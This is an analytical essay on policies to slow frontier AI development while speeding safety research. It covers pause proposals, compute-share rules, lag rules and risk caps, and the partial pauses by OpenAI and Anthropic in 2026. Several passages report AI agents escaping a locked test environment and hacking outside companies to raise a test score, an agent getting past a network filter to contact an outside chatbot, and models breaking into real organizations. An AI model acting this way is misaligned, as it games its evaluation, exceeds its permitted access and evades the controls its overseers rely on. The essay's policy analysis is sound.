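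Carlsmith thinks that ruling out secret research on algorithms would require surveillance much more frightening than inspections of chips and data centres. In 2002 Bostrom put surveillance on his list of technologies to promote, partly because it makes regulation easier to enforce. This struck Nielsen because so many people regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. If he is right, a society that strictly follows the slowing half of differential technological development may have to build a dangerous technology to do so.

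Buterin objects to central control because he thinks the centre is often a source of risk itself. For example, he faulted the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. His soft pause is designed with this risk in mind. It would leave consumer devices alone, and because the signatures would cover all machines or none, no government could quietly exempt its army. He also preferred limits that bind everyone equally over a plan in which the United States first wins the race and then dictates terms to China.

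One weakness of the design is that all three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could shut down the world's industrial AI hardware. If each body has a 16 percent chance of misjudging a harmful shutdown, the same chance each of the five laboratories had of misjudging a harmful release, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 40 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would prevent a single mistaken body from stopping everything, but two captured bodies could then keep the machines running through an emergency.

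Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight over several independent bodies, requiring them to act openly and giving their powers an expiry date. These measures would help against abuse, but each has a drawback. With an expiry date, for instance, anyone waiting to resume development would know exactly when they could.

Power can also become concentrated if nobody slows AI down, since a company or government that wins the race may end up with no equals. A slowdown could give other institutions time to prepare checks on its power. Carlsmith doesn't know which effect is larger. He notes that safety knowledge rarely gets worse during a pause, but the balance of power can. Speeding up safety work isn't neutral either. Nielsen observed that a society that answers dangerous technology with more technology gives more power to those who understand it.

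Someone can accept the principle and all the facts about timing and still reject a world government as a means to safety. This dispute is mostly about tactics. The objection is strong against methods that give some people power over others, but weak against methods that don't, such as a company pausing its own training. For the most extreme methods, the dispute is also about values, because a reduction in risk may not be worth a permanent loss of freedom.

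### Keeping AI researchers on side

Some people in AI safety have avoided discussing slowing AI because they don't want to make enemies of the people who build it. Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI by regulation to fail because voters and politicians like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought they would also backfire by making AI researchers see safety researchers as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear of AI would alienate the top laboratories, and Alexander worried that it would betray friends whose goodwill helps get safety taken seriously.

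Grace objected to the idea that calling for caution betrays AI researchers. She argued that they don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them think the risk is serious. She also argued that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down takes away nothing they were entitled to. She wrote that safety researchers who fear retaliation from the laboratories should say so, rather than claim that calling for caution would be wrong.

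This answers the moral complaint better than the practical one. A safety team that relies on a laboratory for access to its models could lose that access even if the laboratory would be wrong to withdraw it. Grace's better reply to the practical worry is that most people aren't in the AI safety community and have no friendships in the laboratories to protect. People outside the laboratories can campaign for a law when a researcher inside one can't risk doing so.

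Carlsmith's position is weak evidence against Byrnes's prediction. While working at Anthropic, and speaking only for himself, he has argued that it should be illegal for companies to go ahead with AI that could kill everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that they have met clear safety standards. But he is a philosopher, and people who train models for a living may feel differently. Some people sympathetic to a pause also worry that public pressure would lead companies to spend their effort on looking safe.

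This reason is purely tactical, since it is about the harm certain people would do by asking for a slowdown, not about whether slowing would be bad. It weakens as AI researchers come to want a slowdown themselves, and Grace guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would be enough to get a decent slowdown.

### Ambition and comparative advantage

Grace suspected that the stated reasons were only part of the explanation. Some people hope that advanced AI will arrive soon enough to extend their own lives. Others love technology and hate siding with its opponents. Obstructing someone else's project also feels hostile, and seems to need more justification than starting one's own. None of this shows that their arguments are wrong, but it might explain why people who spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence could dismiss an international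 agreement as too ambitious.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that their proposal is too ambitious by citing the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The war shows what governments can do once they are frightened. But the Allies could see their enemy's armies, so the comparison doesn't show that governments will become frightened of AI in time.

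Carlsmith thinks political will might change quickly as AI begins to affect people's lives, and he points out that a low chance of success doesn't settle whether to try. Suppose a campaign has a 2 percent chance of bringing about a slowdown that would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Its expected benefit is 0.2 points. A research grant that costs the same and is certain to lower the risk by 0.1 points is safer, but its expected benefit is half as large. If the campaign's chance of success were 0.5 percent, its expected benefit would be half the grant's.

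The second set of numbers may well be more realistic for a foundation with good scientific contacts and no influence over legislators. Such a foundation can then reasonably spend its whole budget on safety research, because that is where its own money does the most good. It can still hope that a government, or a foundation with better political contacts, will work on slowing AI down.

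## Policies that slow development and speed safety together

Governments and AI companies, unlike foundations, can move chips from capability research to safety research. Several AI policies proposed in 2026 would do this, and in the second half of that year OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training.

The proposals followed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July. More than 1,200 people at the leading companies had signed it by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

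OpenAI backed the letter on similar terms. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the company expected that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it. This condition made the letter easy to sign, but the request still matters because a government that starts preparing only when a slowdown is urgent will have no trained inspectors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded with 23 recommendations. One was to use talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and another was for Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in America, so preparing to slow AI did not mean slowing it in the meantime.

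### Four rules for American laboratories

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, offered the US government four options, which the group called tentative and had worked on for less than a week. The group suggested starting with the simplest option and moving to harder ones as inspectors gained experience, using only one of the two middle options.

| Option | What slows down | What speeds up | What inspectors must see |
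|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all compute in use serving customers | Nearly all work on stronger models | Nothing directly | That no compute goes to training or research |
| Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Capability research, which keeps about 5% | Safety research | Where the compute goes, and whether the safety results are public |
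| A lag of about nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research | Capability research done by AI | Safety research, if the rule exempts it | What each model is working on |
| A cap on existential risk, such as 1% a month | Any step that would exceed the cap | Safety work that keeps a company under the cap | Training, safeguards and internal decisions |

Under the simplest version of the pause, companies would have to idle any chips not serving customers. This rule is easy to check and lets companies keep earning money, but it also takes chips away from safety researchers. In Gan's model, those researchers would learn half as fast as usual. The AI Futures Project wanted to reserve some compute for them but feared that inspectors couldn't distinguish their work from capability research, so it treated the pause as a stopgap. Companies could also weaken the pause by generating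 training data beforehand, and their human researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

The minimum shares address this classification problem by requiring companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute. A company that secretly used those chips for capability research would therefore pay for the research alone and share the benefit with every competitor. But a company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and would keep the safety share at only about 5 percent until the arrangement worked.

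Companies could also disguise research as work for customers. For instance, a company might let an outside firm use its models to generate training data, then buy that data. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Inspectors with extensive access to the companies would check compliance, with help from whistleblowers.

Gan's assumptions give a rough idea of how much each half of the principle contributes here. Raising his laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent would make safety researchers learn about 1.6 times as fast. Capability research would fall from 50 percent to 5, but the AI Futures Project assumed that spillovers from safety work would be worth another 5 percent to it. With the equivalent of 10 percent, it would run at about 0.45 of its former pace. The relative rate would then rise by a factor of about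 3.6, of which slowing contributes 2.2 and speeding 1.6. Without the spillovers it would rise by a factor of about 5.1. (This ignores the growth in the laboratory's stock of chips.)

A lag on the models used for AI research would slow the process in which each model helps to build the next. The lag has the most effect if that process is fast, so people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research would lose little by accepting it. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. But safety researchers also want the strongest models as assistants. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. The lag would then slow automated safety research too.

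#### Limiting risk instead of speed

The cap on risk would limit each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, without setting a speed for development. Independent assessors would estimate that chance, and the government would require every company to stay below the limit. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each run a risk of about 1 percent a month. Their combined chance of causing a catastrophe is 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30, so a slower schedule under a monthly cap can raise the total risk, as Gan found.

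The AI Futures Project admitted that even a 1 percent risk is enormous. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that could destroy an aircraft. The AI Futures Project still considered a well-run risk cap the best of the four options, because it would reward companies for withdrawing a model that misbehaves or for choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times the computing power. A company that wanted to move faster would first have to make its work safer, so the cap would both slow hazardous AI and create demand for safety research.

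But nobody knows how to measure the risk well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile official could use a high one to punish a company. Inspectors can count chips much more objectively. By December the AI Futures Project had stopped recommending this kind of rule for the present. Lifland (2026) wrote for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that limits on research compute were more promising than rules that depend on judging whether safety has kept up.

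#### How much time national rules could buy

If only the United States slowed down, its lead over China would limit the delay. The AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. An international agreement could last for years but would leave a larger overhang if it collapsed.

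The group was confident that strict rules should begin once AI can fully automate programming, which its members' median estimates placed between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether to start sooner, but all wanted trials to begin immediately, especially trials of devoting between 5 and 20 percent of compute to safety. Even 5 percent might require Anthropic to increase its share. Anthropic reported that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in July, which would be 4 percent of its total compute if research used two thirds of the total.

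### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must now slow the improvement of AI so that safety work has time to keep up. He had previously treated slowing as something to prepare for later. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

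He proposed three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where laws obstruct such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow development.

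Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted companies to use the time to run their operations more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability, and test their models for longer. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks. This is close to Bostrom's view that researchers learn most from systems near the dangerous level.

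Delaying the critical level by a year would take a bigger slowdown than the word "pacing" suggests. Development would have to go half as fast if that level is 12 months away at the present speed, and a third as fast if it is 6 months away. Amodei said that progress would still seem fast and that he wasn't proposing to halt training. Both could be true at a third of the present speed, but his September plan included no mechanism that would slow development that much before the second step.

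### The replies from rivals and governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies need to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to ETV Bharat's September report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. He offered Meta's own delay as an example of what a company can do by itself, but relying on voluntary delays leaves the decision with the company that would lose money by waiting.

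President Trump dismissed the idea, calling fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express. But on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary and called for internal controls and outside auditors. The administration also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The US government therefore accepted some protective measures but rejected the slowdown.

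China's reaction was also hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei had made this reaction likely by asking for tighter limits on chip exports to China in the same essay. He wanted America to keep enough of a lead to be able to slow down, but Beijing may see this as a request that China fall further behind.

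The column in The New Indian Express also doubted that anyone could verify an international speed limit. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but left out underground tests. A data centre training a stronger model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This is a good argument against relying on satellites, but it doesn't rule out inspections inside data centres, if governments allow them.

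### From principles to limits

Two proposals published on 30 November were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This wait is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag.

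Lifland estimated that such a rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but if they are roughly right, the initial wait would provide less than half of the extra year that Amodei thought so valuable. To gain the full year, the agency would have to lengthen the wait or combine it with another limit.

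Amodei and Lifland also disagreed about how long safety research needs. Amodei still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, and he thought the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland expected that making them that small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead could provide. His group wanted companies to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiated with China. Under its plan, if the talks failed, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

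The other proposal was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wanted companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before AI passes each of several capability thresholds. To pass the first, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. They also wanted limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could loosen as alignment methods improve.

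This rule would require safeguards to be ready before the danger arrives, so it could slow or stop only companies whose safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had already published its own trend. Perplexity is easier to measure than risk, but a model that predicts text no better than its predecessor might still become more dangerous through further training on computer tasks. OpenAI would also use other tests, and how well the rule worked would depend largely on which ones.

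### What the companies stopped

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if all its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would refuse.

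Both companies nevertheless stopped some work without waiting for the others. Axios reported Altman as saying that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August the company said it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, added that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

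Anthropic's pause that summer was also partial, as it didn't stop all training. In July, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

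OpenAI's next and broadest pause came in late September, when it stopped all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in tests.

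Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November. People were already using them, so the pause must have ended at least in part within eight weeks. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards enough by then, but the release is not evidence that it did.

Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted to use the time to improve alignment and make its models harder to steal. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

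These measures probably differ in strength more than they seem to. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was somewhat too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run waits, so they can recover most of the lost time. The 14-day rule would do more if the company kept it up, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

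Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself quickly, the waits would total only 12 weeks. He is right that this is tiny compared with the danger Amodei describes. But the rule is cleverly designed because it exempts safety research. Anthropic's safety researchers can use the strongest model two weeks before its capability researchers can, so the rule slows capability work and gives safety work a head start.

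### Where the time went

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date for pretraining or could tell when it really begins, and that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The essay conceded that some delay had probably occurred. Anthropic had told investors about it in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

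Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies had given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't see what the newest model is working on, they can't verify even a 14-day rule.

The best evidence that a company moved resources as well as stopping work is Anthropic's post of 31 August, which reported moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is many compared with the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at four companies. But neither security nor reliability work is alignment research. Security makes a model harder to steal or misuse, and reliability may only mean that customers' services fail less often. The engineers also came from products, so the transfer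 resembles Gan's safety floor, which takes resources from customers rather than from capability research.

OpenAI said it used its September pause for safety and security work and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal. The claim about safety work is plausible because the company's agents had just gotten past its controls, which gave it an obvious fault to repair. Repairing such a fault before continuing is a sensible use of a few weeks, but it is a narrower task than learning how to align much stronger models, which Amodei hoped to do with an extra year or two.

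The pauses show that a leading AI company can stop valuable work for weeks without waiting for its rivals, which some versions of the race argument give reason to doubt. They don't show that several companies can slow down together for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI announced its broadest pause, and OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, while its next pretraining run was on hold.

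There is also no good evidence that the pauses improved the relative rate. Even if every company in the world had halted all capability research for six weeks while protective work continued at its usual speed, a three-year exposure gap would have shrunk by less than 4 percent. The actual pauses covered much less, at a time when Amodei thought AI was advancing drastically faster than before. Safety research may have sped up as well, but the companies haven't published figures that would allow a comparison. Anthropic could provide one by repeating its July count of research compute at the end of the year. A safety share well above 6 percent would be evidence of a lasting shift of resources, but it wouldn't show how much the researchers had learned.
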